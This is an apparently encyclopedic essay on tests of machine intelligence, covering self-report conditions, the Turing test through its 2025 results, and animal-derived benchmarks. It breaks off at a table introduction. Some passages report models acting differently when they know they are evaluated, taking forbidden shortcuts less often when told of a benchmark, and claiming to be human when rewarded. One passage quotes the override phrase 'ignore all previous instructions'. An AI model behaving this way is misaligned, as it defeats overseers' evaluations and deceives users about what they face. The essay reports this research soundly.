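# Tests a machine should pass before its intelligence can be questioned or understood

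## What has to be true before questioning a machine can tell us anything

A milestone test is one or more tasks that someone proposes as a sign that a machine has reached a stated level of ability, often well below the human level. The best known is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine answers questions and tries to pass for a person. Other tests come from research on animals and small children. People mostly use these tests to argue about whether a machine deserves to be called intelligent, but they can also use them for the more modest purpose of deciding whether we can learn anything by asking a machine about itself or looking inside it.

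For much of the history of computing, anyone who wanted to know why a program gave an answer could read the rules a programmer had written. Today's leading systems are trained instead, which means their behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, that were adjusted on data or by reward. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed and are the same for every user. The system's neural network also computes other numbers, called activations, afresh for each input.

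Two kinds of trained system matter most here. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text by predicting what comes next, usually after further training to follow instructions. A reinforcement-learning agent tries actions and learns which ones bring reward, as some game-playing programs do. No one can simply read off the rules that either kind of system follows. Anthropic, which makes Claude, admits in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how its models do most of what they do.

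### Watching, asking and looking inside

That leaves three ways to learn about a system: watch what it does, ask it, or examine its internals. An example from the same Anthropic work shows how much their results can differ. Watching Claude add 36 and 59 shows that it gets the right answer, 95, but it could have used a memorised table, the method taught in school, or something else. When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it described the school method, carrying the one. They found that this explanation was wrong only when they traced the activations, which showed two computations running in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit.

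Looking inside a model is more convincing when researchers also intervene, deliberately changing its activations to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. When Claude was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the Anthropic team replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. But researchers needed a few hours to make sense of how the model processed a prompt of only tens of words, and even on short prompts the method captured only a fraction of the computation.

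Observing a system can also mislead us, because it may behave differently when it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its results considerably, and accurate and inaccurate descriptions moved them in opposite directions.

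*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points to a related effect. When peralice added one line to a task saying that it belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate at which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This may fit Hsu and Arnesen's result, since "measures agent behaviour" partly reveals the test's purpose. But the experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

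Questioning a machine requires no laboratory, and one question can address matters that would take a long time to observe. In this report, interrogation means asking a system questions to learn about the system itself. The interrogator is the person or program that asks the questions and judges the answers.

### Four conditions for a useful answer

Interrogation asks more of the machine than the other two routes do. Four things have to hold:

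1. The system can use language.
2. It has stable states for an answer to report.
3. Its answers depend on those states.
4. It does not misreport them.

The list is an organising device of this reference and not a standard taxonomy, though researchers have worked on each item.

Language is the easiest requirement to check. An agent that can only output moves on a board cannot answer a question, whatever is going on inside it. But fluency alone proves little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that could seem intelligent to ordinary observers for quite long periods.

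The need for **stable states** is easier to overlook. In the game Bulls-and-Cows, one player picks a secret five-digit number and tells the other how many digits in each guess are right and in place, and how many are right but misplaced. For *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) played five games with ChatGPT Voice on 26 November 2026, with ChatGPT keeping the secret number. In every game it said it had picked a number, but its scores eventually contradicted one another, so that no five-digit number fitted them all. In the fourth game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility, but when the guesser offered that number, ChatGPT scored it as having two digits in place.

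There was probably no number. Kocakir and Ugurdag go through the places where one could have been:

- The weights are shared by all users, and a conversation does not alter them.
- The transcript is visible to the player, so a number written there would be no secret.
- The cache that speeds up the computation contains only what follows from the transcript.
- Private reasoning could hold a number, but many systems throw it away after each turn, and OpenAI has not documented whether the voice product keeps it.

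The study is small, covering five games in one language on one account. The argument about storage relies on published descriptions of how such products work, not on the number of games.

Good play would not have settled the matter either, because a host with no number can choose each score so that at least one number still fits all the scores so far. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated such a host, and games against it took 5.92 guesses on average, the same as games against a host with a real secret number. Consistent answers therefore don't prove that a machine has a stable state, since a skilled improviser can give them too.

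Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, used arithmetic to detect this improvising. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate trials whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. If a system settles on one number and answers truthfully, its rates of "yes" must add up to 1, whatever the range. For 11 of the 17 models the total was below 0.05, meaning they answered "no" almost every time. One version of GPT-4o came close to the right total, at 1.085, but its total was 2.18 with a range of three numbers and 0.08 with a range of twenty. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and the ChatGPT games suggest that the difficulty persists in at least one later product.

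A model may even describe the problem correctly and then fail to account for it. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli et al., 2026) reproduces a transcript in which Gemini 3 writes that its secret word does not appear anywhere in the conversation and that it has no hidden memory to hold one. It then offers to continue the game by mentally locking in a word.

Language models still have some stable states. Their weights persist from one conversation to the next, so an answer about a lasting tendency, such as which requests a model usually refuses, can be right or wrong. Other states last only a moment. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude, while writing a rhyming couplet, had represented the word "rabbit" before it began the line ending in that word. When they suppressed that representation, the line ended in "habit". So it makes more sense to ask whether this condition holds for a particular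 question than whether it holds for a machine.

**Dependence** means that a system's account of itself is causally linked to what it describes. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 lacked this link, because it came from something other than the method Claude used. A self-report is a system's statement about its own states, knowledge or behaviour. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) count a self-report as introspection only if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the state it describes. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini's description included reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. They attribute this to imitation, since the model had learned from people's descriptions of how they write.

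It is not enough for a model's answers about itself to be true. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model can correctly describe itself as a transformer-based language model (a transformer is the usual network design) merely because it learned the phrase in training.

Researchers disagree about how direct the causal link between a model's internal state and its report of that state must be. Comșa and Shanahan accept a case in which Gemini judged its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its wording is, from the text it had produced. Lindsey requires a link that does not run through the output, which would rule this case out. The stricter rule seems better for deciding whether a model has private access to its states. An interrogator who only wants to know the temperature can use the looser rule, provided the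 answers are reliable. They were not reliable in Comșa and Shanahan's example, where the model was right at the low setting and wrong at the high one.

**Misreporting** can spoil an answer even when the other three conditions hold. An interrogator can look for it by asking a question whose true answer they already know, such as "Are you an AI?" In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne tested eight leading models. All eight concealed that they were AI when the operator instructed them to, and seven claimed to be human without that instruction when the task rewarded it. In *RealityTest*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues built a broader test around the ways people actually ask the question. "Misreport" is deliberately weaker than "lie", because an interrogator can establish that an answer is false without settling whether the machine intended anything by it. Turing's game rewards misreporting, since a machine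 that always told the truth would lose when asked if it was an AI.

### What a "yes" is worth

Suppose an interrogator thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has some trait, and that systems with the trait answer "yes" 90% of the time, compared with 85% for systems without it. Among 100 systems of each kind, 175 would answer "yes", and 90 of those would have the trait. The interrogator therefore learns almost nothing from a "yes", which raises the estimate only from 50% to about 51%.

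If the second figure falls to 10%, 90 of the 100 "yes" answers come from systems with the trait, so a system that answers "yes" has a 90% chance of having it.

Systems with the trait say "yes" equally often in both cases. The cases differ only in how often systems without the trait also say "yes." A "yes" multiplies the odds that a system has the trait by the ratio of these two rates, which is about 1.06 in the first case and 9 in the second. Asking again helps little in the first case, because ten independent "yes" answers would raise belief only to about 64%, and ten answers from one model are unlikely to be independent. The result also depends on how common the trait is. If only 1% of systems have it, a "yes" at the better ratio raises belief to about 8%.

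In the Bulls-and-Cows games, a host with a secret number will tell the player that it has one. ChatGPT Voice said the same thing five times out of five, apparently without having a number. Since the assurance is about as likely without a number as with one, it should not change anybody's belief. Tests can show how much evidence an answer provides, but this requires trying the question on systems already known to lack the trait.

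### Ways a test can mislead

A test can go wrong too, and the usual ways have names.

**Contamination** is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports that models tested on GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, scored significantly lower on new problems of a similar kind, probably because the GSM8K problems were in their training data. Self-reports have the same weakness, as the elephant poem shows, because the training data is full of people describing their inner lives. Comșa and Shanahan chose sampling temperature for their other case partly because humans have nothing like it, so there were no human reports to copy.

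**Construct validity** is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. An old example of a test that lacked it involved Clever Hans, a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Melanie Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the horse could not see the questioner's face. The test had measured how well Hans read faces. The questioners had been supplying the answers without knowing it, which should worry every interrogator. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 published tests for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the test was valid.

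**Chance level** is the score that guessing alone would give. Mitchell describes experiments in which infants watched one puppet help a climber and another hinder it, then reached for one of the two. An infant with no preference would pick the helper half the time, so 50% is the level to beat. In a small sample, a score above chance can easily be luck. Guessing on ten two-choice questions gets six or more right about 38% of the time. Yet only 16% of the articles in the Bean review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

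**Competence** is a general ability, and **performance** is success on one particular task. Hans performed without the competence, but competence without performance also happens. Jean Piaget observed that infants under about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they do not understand that it still exists. Many later researchers think infants do understand this, but don't search because they forget the toy or cannot coordinate the movements needed to reach it. A machine may likewise fail a test because of the test's format, even if it has the competence being tested.

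Language models did not develop in the order people once expected, and ChatGPT Voice can chat fluently through a game while failing to remember five digits. In the older view, machines would progress from the level of an insect to that of a rat, then a child, then an adult. Language would come late, so any machine that could be questioned would already have the memory and ability to keep track of its surroundings that a rat or a small child has. Interrogators would not need to check for these abilities separately.

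## The imitation game, from Turing's proposal to the 2025 result

The most famous milestone test starts with conversation, which the older view put near the end of the sequence. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) set out to consider whether machines can think, but found the question too vague to use. He pointed out that if "think" means whatever people ordinarily use it to mean, an opinion poll would have to settle the question, which is absurd. He replaced the question with one about a game.

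In the game, an interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and sends them typed questions to find out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. On a literal reading, the machine pretends to be a woman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the usual reading, in which the machine pretends to be a human being and its rival is a person of either sex.

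Typing hides looks and voices, which Turing considered irrelevant to thinking, but lets the interrogator ask about almost anything. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about 30 seconds, the respondent gives the sum as 105621, though the correct total is 105721. Turing does not mention the error, but later in the paper he explains that a machine playing the game well would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

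Turing also wanted to allow machines whose own engineers could not satisfactorily describe how they worked, because they had built them by largely experimental methods. That description fits today's trained systems reasonably well.

### The forecast and the pass mark

Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. This was a forecast, though people often treat it as the pass mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats both the percentage and the five minutes as settings that anyone running the test can change. A machine would meet the forecast if interrogators picked it as the human 30% of the time, whereas interrogators who could not tell the players apart would pick it half the time.

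This confusion led some people to announce in 2014 that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, after it fooled 33% of the judges in a competition. A program called PC Therapist had fooled half its judges in 1991, and Cleverbot fooled a larger share in 2011. All three trials were too small to show much about an average interrogator. At the end of the twentieth century, when Turing expected machines to succeed, a few unsubtle questions were enough to expose every entrant in the Loebner Prize, an annual competition based on his game.

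### Reasons to doubt a pass

The judges may just be gullible. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, imitates a psychiatrist, and Block explains in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* how simple the program is. It looks for keywords and ranks them. "Father" ranks above "everybody", so if you type "My father is afraid of everybody", it replies with a question about what else comes to mind when you think of your father. It swaps "you" and "I" to return your remark as a question. It stores sentences containing "my" and returns to them when a later remark has no keyword, and it has some stock lines for when nothing else applies. Even so, Weizenbaum's secretary wanted to talk to it in private and asked him to leave the room. Block thought it silly that whether a machine thinks should depend on how easily people are fooled.

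But the secretary was not playing Turing's game, in which the interrogator knows that one of the two players is a machine and tries to identify it. Block himself says ELIZA rarely lasts long against someone who sets out to explore its abilities. If this reply is right, ELIZA should do badly in a properly run imitation game, which researchers can check.

Other critics think the game is too hard, and for the wrong reasons. Turing himself raised the objection that a machine might think in its own way and still fail to pass for a man, just as a man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Robert French argued that questions about unconscious associations would expose any machine that had not lived a human life. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he expected English speakers to agree that "Flugblogs"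 is a bad name for a breakfast cereal, that "Flugly" suits a teddy bear, and that pens are better as weapons than grand pianos are as wheelbarrows. He argued that nobody could program a machine to make such judgments, because nobody could write down all the associations behind them.

This would make a failure uninformative, but it does not count against a pass. Turing called the objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if some machine can play well. French's premise has also weakened. The encyclopedia entry reports that its own authors disagree about "Flugly", and it asks why a machine that learns could not pick up such associations as children do. Turing, who also proposed building a childlike machine and educating it, would presumably have asked the same. Language models learn from vast amounts of text by people who have these associations, so nobody has to list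 them for a machine any more, though the models may not have absorbed them all.

What remains of the complaint is the game's demand for pretence, which an honest machine could not meet.

Block's main argument applies even if the judges are not gullible. He imagined a machine that stores every possible one-hour conversation in which one side's lines are sensible. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second line. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types out the fourth. It would have a sensible answer to everything, but Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster, since all the cleverness would belong to the people who had prepared the conversations. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends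 on the processing that produces it, so two systems could behave alike in every possible situation and only one of them be intelligent.

No one could build this machine. The computer scientist Drew McDermott calculated that a table for a conversation of 50 exchanges would need about 10<sup>22278</sup> entries, far more than the observable universe could hold. A real machine that passes is therefore not using such a table. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses an actual pass on these grounds, but it doesn't refute Block's principle, because he needs the machine only to be conceivable.

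McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes the principle. He imagines a program that models a human mind and that we would accept as intelligent. Programmers often speed up a program by computing some results in advance and storing them. If this is done automatically and taken far enough, the program becomes Block's table, though nobody has written any of the answers. McDermott argues that we should grant the table whatever mental states we granted the original program, and that the lookup step seems trivial only because the table already stores the results of the computation.

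I think this refutes the toaster comparison, but a purely behavioural test is still inadequate. The conversation would be the same whether the table came from a model of a mind or from a roomful of scriptwriters, so anyone who cares about the difference has to find out how the machine got its answers. Smaller tables are also possible. A system with stored answers to common questions could do well for five minutes, which is another form of the contamination problem.

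The philosopher John Searle's objection applies to any computer program, not only to lookup tables. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the ones that come in. The people outside treat these exchanges as questions and answers, and the rules are so good that his answers match a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running a program has nothing that he lacks in the room, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. He says explicitly that the adequacy of the Turing test is one of the points at issue.

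According to the systems reply, Searle is only one component, and the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand a word of Chinese.

That answer is weaker than it looks. If Searle had memorised a program that could discuss anything in Chinese, a great deal would be happening in his head that he could not follow. His sincere denial that he understood Chinese would be evidence about him, but not necessarily about the rest of what was happening there. Searle anticipates this objection and replies that the Chinese part of him would know only that one squiggle follows another, but this assumes what his argument was supposed to establish.

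In *Minds, Machines and Searle*, Harnad found none of the attempted refutations of Searle's Chinese room argument convincing, but concluded that the argument applies only to purely symbolic models of the mind. It's unclear whether this exempts language models. They are neural networks, but they run as programs on digital computers, and Searle argued that even a simulation of a brain built from water pipes wouldn't understand.

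Searle concedes that if a robot behaved just like a human being, it would be rational to suppose that it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He would stop supposing so if he learned that a formal program produced the behaviour. So even Searle treats behaviour as evidence, though other evidence can overturn it. Turing asked for little more than this. He noted that we cannot prove other people think either, and that we follow a "polite convention" that they do. Block and Searle show that passing the test does not guarantee a mind. How much evidence a pass provides depends on how long the games last, how skilled the interrogators are and what they ask.

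### What happened when people played it

For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-party game with 126 psychology undergraduates and then with 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four of them as interrogator. The interrogator had two chats side by side, one with another participant and one with a machine. After at most five minutes, they had to say which was the human, how confident they were and why. The analysis covers 1,023 games, which had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

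The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA. All three language models had instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with recent news and other facts that a participant would know. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also had the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, doesn't pretend to know much about the world, mostly answers in fewer than five words and never ends a sentence with a full stop. Every machine's replies arrived after a delay that imitated reading, thinking and typing.

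A machine's win rate is the share of its games in which the interrogator chose it as the human. Guessing would give 50%.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
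| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Inattentive interrogators would also choose each player half the time, so a machine could seem to pass just because they weren't trying. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this. Interrogators in both groups chose it significantly less often than chance, so they could identify the person when the machine was weak. This supports the reply to the gullibility objection only in part, since ELIZA still won nearly a quarter of its games. Some interrogators chose it because it was unlike the AI they knew, including one who didn't think an AI would be so rude.

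The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona is the firmest, because it won significantly more than half its games in both groups. LLaMa with the persona did so only online. Without the persona, both models clearly lost among the undergraduates. Their online results were not significantly below 50%, but each played fewer than 80 games there, and a shortfall is less likely to be significant in a small sample. GPT-4.5's 42% online would have counted as a failure if it had stayed the same over a couple of hundred games.

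Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late. It required a win rate of 30%, which both models exceeded overall even without the persona. But ELIZA reached 27% among the online participants, so 30% is a low standard.

Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre to see how the other player would react, or when they tried a jailbreak such as "ignore all previous instructions", which is meant to make a model drop its instructions. Few of them did either. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in half. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Interrogators tested knowledge and reasoning, as Turing had in mind, in only 12% of games, and asked directly whether the player was human in 19%.

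The interrogators' reasons were mostly about style and the flow of the conversation. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that a player was human. Turing expected a machine to hide its skill at arithmetic, and in 2025 the winning prompt had the model hide most of its general knowledge too.

Jones and Bergen argue that it makes no difference whether the credit belongs to the model or to whoever wrote the prompt, since developers could train a model to behave that way by default. That seems right if the question is whether machines can pass for people, but the distinction matters more if the win rate is supposed to measure intelligence. Changing GPT-4.5's instructions raised its win rate from 36% to 73%, with the same weights. GPT-4o, which can write programs and translate between languages, did no better than a keyword matcher from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen conclude that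 the test is fundamentally one of humanlikeness. They add that tricks of style alone cannot explain the results, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in every game it won. But a real person can also lose because of style, and style was the most common reason that interrogators gave for their decisions.

### Good imitation or poor judgment

A perfect imitation of a person would win half its games. GPT-4.5 won 73%, so its messages must have differed from people's in some way that the interrogators mistook for a sign of a human.

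*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encoding, readout and meta-readout. *Encoding* is the information in a text about whether a person or a machine produced it. *Readout* is an interrogator's use of that information, and *meta-readout* is the interrogator's ability to say which features of the text guided the judgment. A machine can pass because its text no longer contains this information, in which case no interrogator could do better than guess, or because the interrogator fails to use information that is still there. An ordinary Turing test cannot show which of these happened.

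To separate them, Zhao and colleagues used short written answers to questions about stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. They kept only correct answers, so that nobody could spot the machine by its mistakes, and paired each AI answer with a human one. More than 3,800 people each judged a single pair. About half had to find the AI's answer, and the rest had to find the human's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each judged the pairs that contained their own answers.

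They measured success with d′ ("d-prime"), which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a habit of favouring one response. Suppose the task is to find the AI's answer. The hit rate is how often interrogators say "first" when the AI's answer came first, and the false-alarm rate is how often they say "first" when it came second. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. People who guess have equal rates and a d′ of 0, even if they nearly always say "first". A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give z-values of about 1 and −1, so d′ is about 2. A negative d′ means that the interrogator tends to choose the wrong answer.

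| Interrogator | Whose answers, against people's | d′ when finding the AI | d′ when finding the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People were much worse at telling GPT-5's answers from a human's than they were with GPT-4's, and they were close to guessing when they had to find the human. As an interrogator, GPT-5 did far better on the same answers. Its scores are closer to perfect than they look, because the highest possible d′ was only about 2.6. Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ from four judgments per pair in each order and adjusted extreme rates, which limited how high it could go.

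A simple statistical classifier, using twelve features such as length, typing errors and punctuation, separated GPT-4's answers from people's with 98.3% accuracy and GPT-5's with 92.5%. GPT-5's imitation was a little better, but its answers still contained most of the clues that people missed. Many interrogators seem to have kept treating length as a sign of AI because GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, although GPT-5's were not. Denser punctuation and fewer typing errors were better signs. When GPT-4 was asked to find the human answer, it favoured the longer one, which was usually its own.

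GPT-5 was a better interrogator than people were, but people did better on meta-readout. Zhao and colleagues compared the reasons interrogators gave with the features that predicted their choices. GPT-5 named many of the right features but often got their direction wrong. For instance, it cited greater detail as a sign of AI, but greater detail predicted that it would choose "human". People's explanations matched their choices more closely.

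The 92.5% cannot be carried over to Jones and Bergen's chats, because the study used single written answers and gave no instruction to seem human. A persona prompt that bans full stops and apostrophes interferes with the kind of clue the classifier used. Better detection also doesn't mean better judgment of intelligence. All the answers in the study were correct, and the absence of typing errors has no bearing on whether the writer understood the story.

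### What a pass shows

A pass like GPT-4.5's shows that a machine can hold a short, open-ended conversation with a stranger who is trying to expose it as a machine, and can stay in character throughout. No earlier program had reliably shown this ability. The result has been cited in *Nature* as evidence for human-level AI. It establishes only the first condition for questioning a machine about itself, which is that the machine can use language.

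Winning the game is either no evidence that a machine meets the other conditions or evidence that it doesn't. GPT-4.5 told an interrogator what it had been doing that day, though it had no day to describe. Five minutes of consistent answers could be improvised, as with the Bulls-and-Cows host that had no number. The machine also won by misreporting what it was, so an interrogator who learns that a system is good at this game has a reason to trust its account of itself less.

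A pass shows which signs judges rely on and whether those signs still work, and both can change while the machine stays the same. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answers, though Jones and Bergen found that they had no consistent advantage in live games. Neither experiment used expert interrogators or paid people more for being right. Five minutes of small talk with a student is the weakest form of the test that Turing's paper allows. An interrogator who had read the 2025 results would open by saying something strange.

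## Tests borrowed from animals: rats, mice and crows

Rats cannot play the imitation game, but they can find their way around an unfamiliar building and remember where the food was. For most of the history of AI, no robot could do either reliably. Several researchers therefore proposed matching animals as a step toward human intelligence, expecting machines to match a rat or a mouse well before a person.

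### Why animals came first

Computers had outdone people at arithmetic since the 1950s, yet early robots with cameras and arms took hours to find and grasp a few wooden blocks. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), the roboticist Hans Moravec explained this by evolution. Our ancestors evolved to see and move well over hundreds of millions of years, whereas longhand calculation is a recent skill that human brains perform slowly and badly. He proposed that engineers follow evolution's route, since every small step had produced a creature that could survive.

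Moravec used the retina to estimate how much computing power a machine would need to match a brain. The retina checks about a million regions of an image for edges and movement, roughly ten times a second. A robot's vision program needs a few hundred instructions for each check, so the retina does the work of a computer running at over 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). He scaled this figure up to estimate 50,000 MIPS for a rat's brain and nearly 100 million MIPS for a human's, and called the extrapolation risky.

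He then described four generations of robots. The first, with the computing power of a lizard (5,000 MIPS), would do simple chores but cope only with situations its programs covered. He thought it might arrive by 2010. A mouse-like second generation would learn from reward and punishment, and a monkey-like third would rehearse actions in a simulation of the world before trying them. The fourth would reason abstractly, as people do.

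Moravec's monkey-like robot is the first of his robots that anyone could usefully question. If someone asked why there were candles on the table, it would consult its simulation of the house, its owner and itself, and reply honestly that it had put them there because its owner liked candlelit dinners. That answer would meet all four conditions for learning from what a machine says about itself.

In a talk in April 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, named as a goal "An AI that can do everything a rat can do", according to the forum post *Deepmind Plans for Rat-Level AI*. The post's author took this to be a short-term aim and thought that reaching it within a couple of years would justify predicting much earlier dates for AI in general. One reader was less impressed because DeepMind's successes at Atari games and Go came in settings that a computer can simulate perfectly,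 which gives a program unlimited practice.

Rodney Brooks, whose companies have built millions of household robots, was more cautious. On 1 January 2018, he predicted that an AI system "at the level of a mouse" would come no earlier than 2030. He required that system to have an ongoing existence, in which no day repeats another. He predicted that a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would come no earlier than 2048, and a machine with a six-year-old's understanding of people later still. The mouse and dog predictions, which only an early success could refute, were still open when Brooks reviewed them in August 2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

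None of these goals came with a test. Moravec's figures measure hardware, and a single AI chip now performs more operations per second than he estimated for a human brain. Hassabis did not list what his "everything" includes, and people will disagree about whether a robot seems faithful. Anyone who wants to know whether a machine has reached the level of a rat needs a way to find out what rats can do.

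### Testing a subject that cannot answer

Psychologists have been designing tests of animals' abilities for more than a century. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes three rules these psychologists follow. Apart from the ability under study, the task should require only things the animal can certainly do, such as moving about and wanting food. Success should depend on the ability under study. The experimenter should also remove or control for every other way of succeeding, such as following the smell of food through a maze. The first rule would be hard to apply to a wholly unknown agent, because the experimenter would not know what it wanted or how it moved.

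The AI researcher Matthew Crosby described an animal test to IEEE Spectrum in 2019. An animal faces some opaque, upside-down cups. The experimenter repeatedly puts food under cup A, and the animal learns to fetch it. Then the experimenter puts food under A and moves it to B in full view. Chimpanzees go straight to B, but many animals go back to A.

While the food is always under A, an animal that keeps track of the food and one that has merely learned to go to A make the same choice every time. Moving the food to B shows which is which, because only the first animal should now choose B. Much of the skill in animal psychology is finding such cases, where two explanations of the same behaviour predict different things.

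An animal that chooses B appears to have **object permanence**, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. Piaget thought infants under about nine months lacked it. But the animal might instead smell the food, read the experimenter's face as Clever Hans did, or go to whichever cup a hand touched last. To rule out these explanations, an experimenter can put the smell of food under every cup, wear a mask, and touch the empty cup last. Even then, the animal could be using a cue that the experimenter didn't think of.

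Researchers have run versions of the hidden-food task with infants, several primate species and four parrot species. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Animal-AI Environment* that researchers still disagree about how animals and infants keep track of hidden objects.

In Crosby's other example, food floats in a tube of water, too far down for a crow to reach, as in one of Aesop's fables. Crows learn to drop in stones, which raises the water and brings the food up. A crow might simply have learned that dropping things into the tube leads to food. To check this, the experimenter also supplies pieces of cork, which float and don't raise the water, and the crows use the stones.

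### The Animal-AI Olympics

In 2019 Crosby and his colleagues turned experiments like these into a competition for AI, the Animal-AI Olympics. AI had already beaten people at Go and poker, and Crosby and Beyret wrote in their announcement that it was "now time to tackle the easy ones".

The competition took place in a simulated, fenced square arena, 40 units across. The agent is a ball one unit wide that sees through a single camera, senses its own speed, and can move forwards or backwards and turn. Green and yellow balls are food. Touching a red ball or a red patch of floor ends the task in failure, and the agent loses points for as long as it stays on an orange patch. It also loses points over time, which gives it a reason to hurry, as hunger does for an animal. Walls, ramps, tunnels and boxes turn the arena into a maze, a detour or a tool-use problem, and the experimenter can switch off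 the lights.

Entrants could train their agents with the arena and all its objects in any way they liked, but the organisers kept the tests secret. By contrast, developers normally test game-playing programs on the game they trained on, or on slight variations of it, where a memorised trick works as well as understanding. The test set, later published as the Animal-AI Testbed, has 300 tasks in ten levels of 30. Each task has three versions that differ in details such as the starting position, which makes 900 versions in all.

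The competition received more than 60 entries, according to GoodAI, one of the project's backers. Most were reinforcement-learning agents. Halfway through, Beyret and colleagues reported a best score of around 40%. The leading agents were better at navigating and choosing between rewards than at object permanence or planning. An agent called Trrrrr eventually won, and one called ironbar came second.

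Detours gave the agents particular trouble. In a detour task, the food is behind a barrier, so the agent must first move away from the food, or at least around the barrier, to reach it. The Animal-AI Olympics website pairs one group of 36 tests with a study of dingoes on this kind of task. The best team on these tests, Trrrrr, passed 12, and the top ten teams averaged 12%. On nine tests involving cylinders, the team ironbar passed seven.

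### Children in the same arena

Beyret and colleagues had also said that people score close to 100% on the tests, but nobody had checked this carefully. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, asked children aged 6 to 10 to play 40 of the tasks online, four from each level. The children first watched a two-minute video and had some practice rounds. Fifty-nine finished, but seven had failed too many of the easiest tasks, perhaps in some cases because of a browser crash. The analysis therefore compared the other 52 with the 30 AI agents that had met the same standard on those tasks.

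An agent or child who instantly collected every available point would score 1. The children averaged 0.61 and the agents 0.34. The best agents, Trrrrr and ironbar, scored about 0.49, higher than only about a fifth of the children.

The table compares agents and children at each level. The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen agent outscored a randomly chosen child, counting ties as half. It would be 50% if the two groups were equally good.

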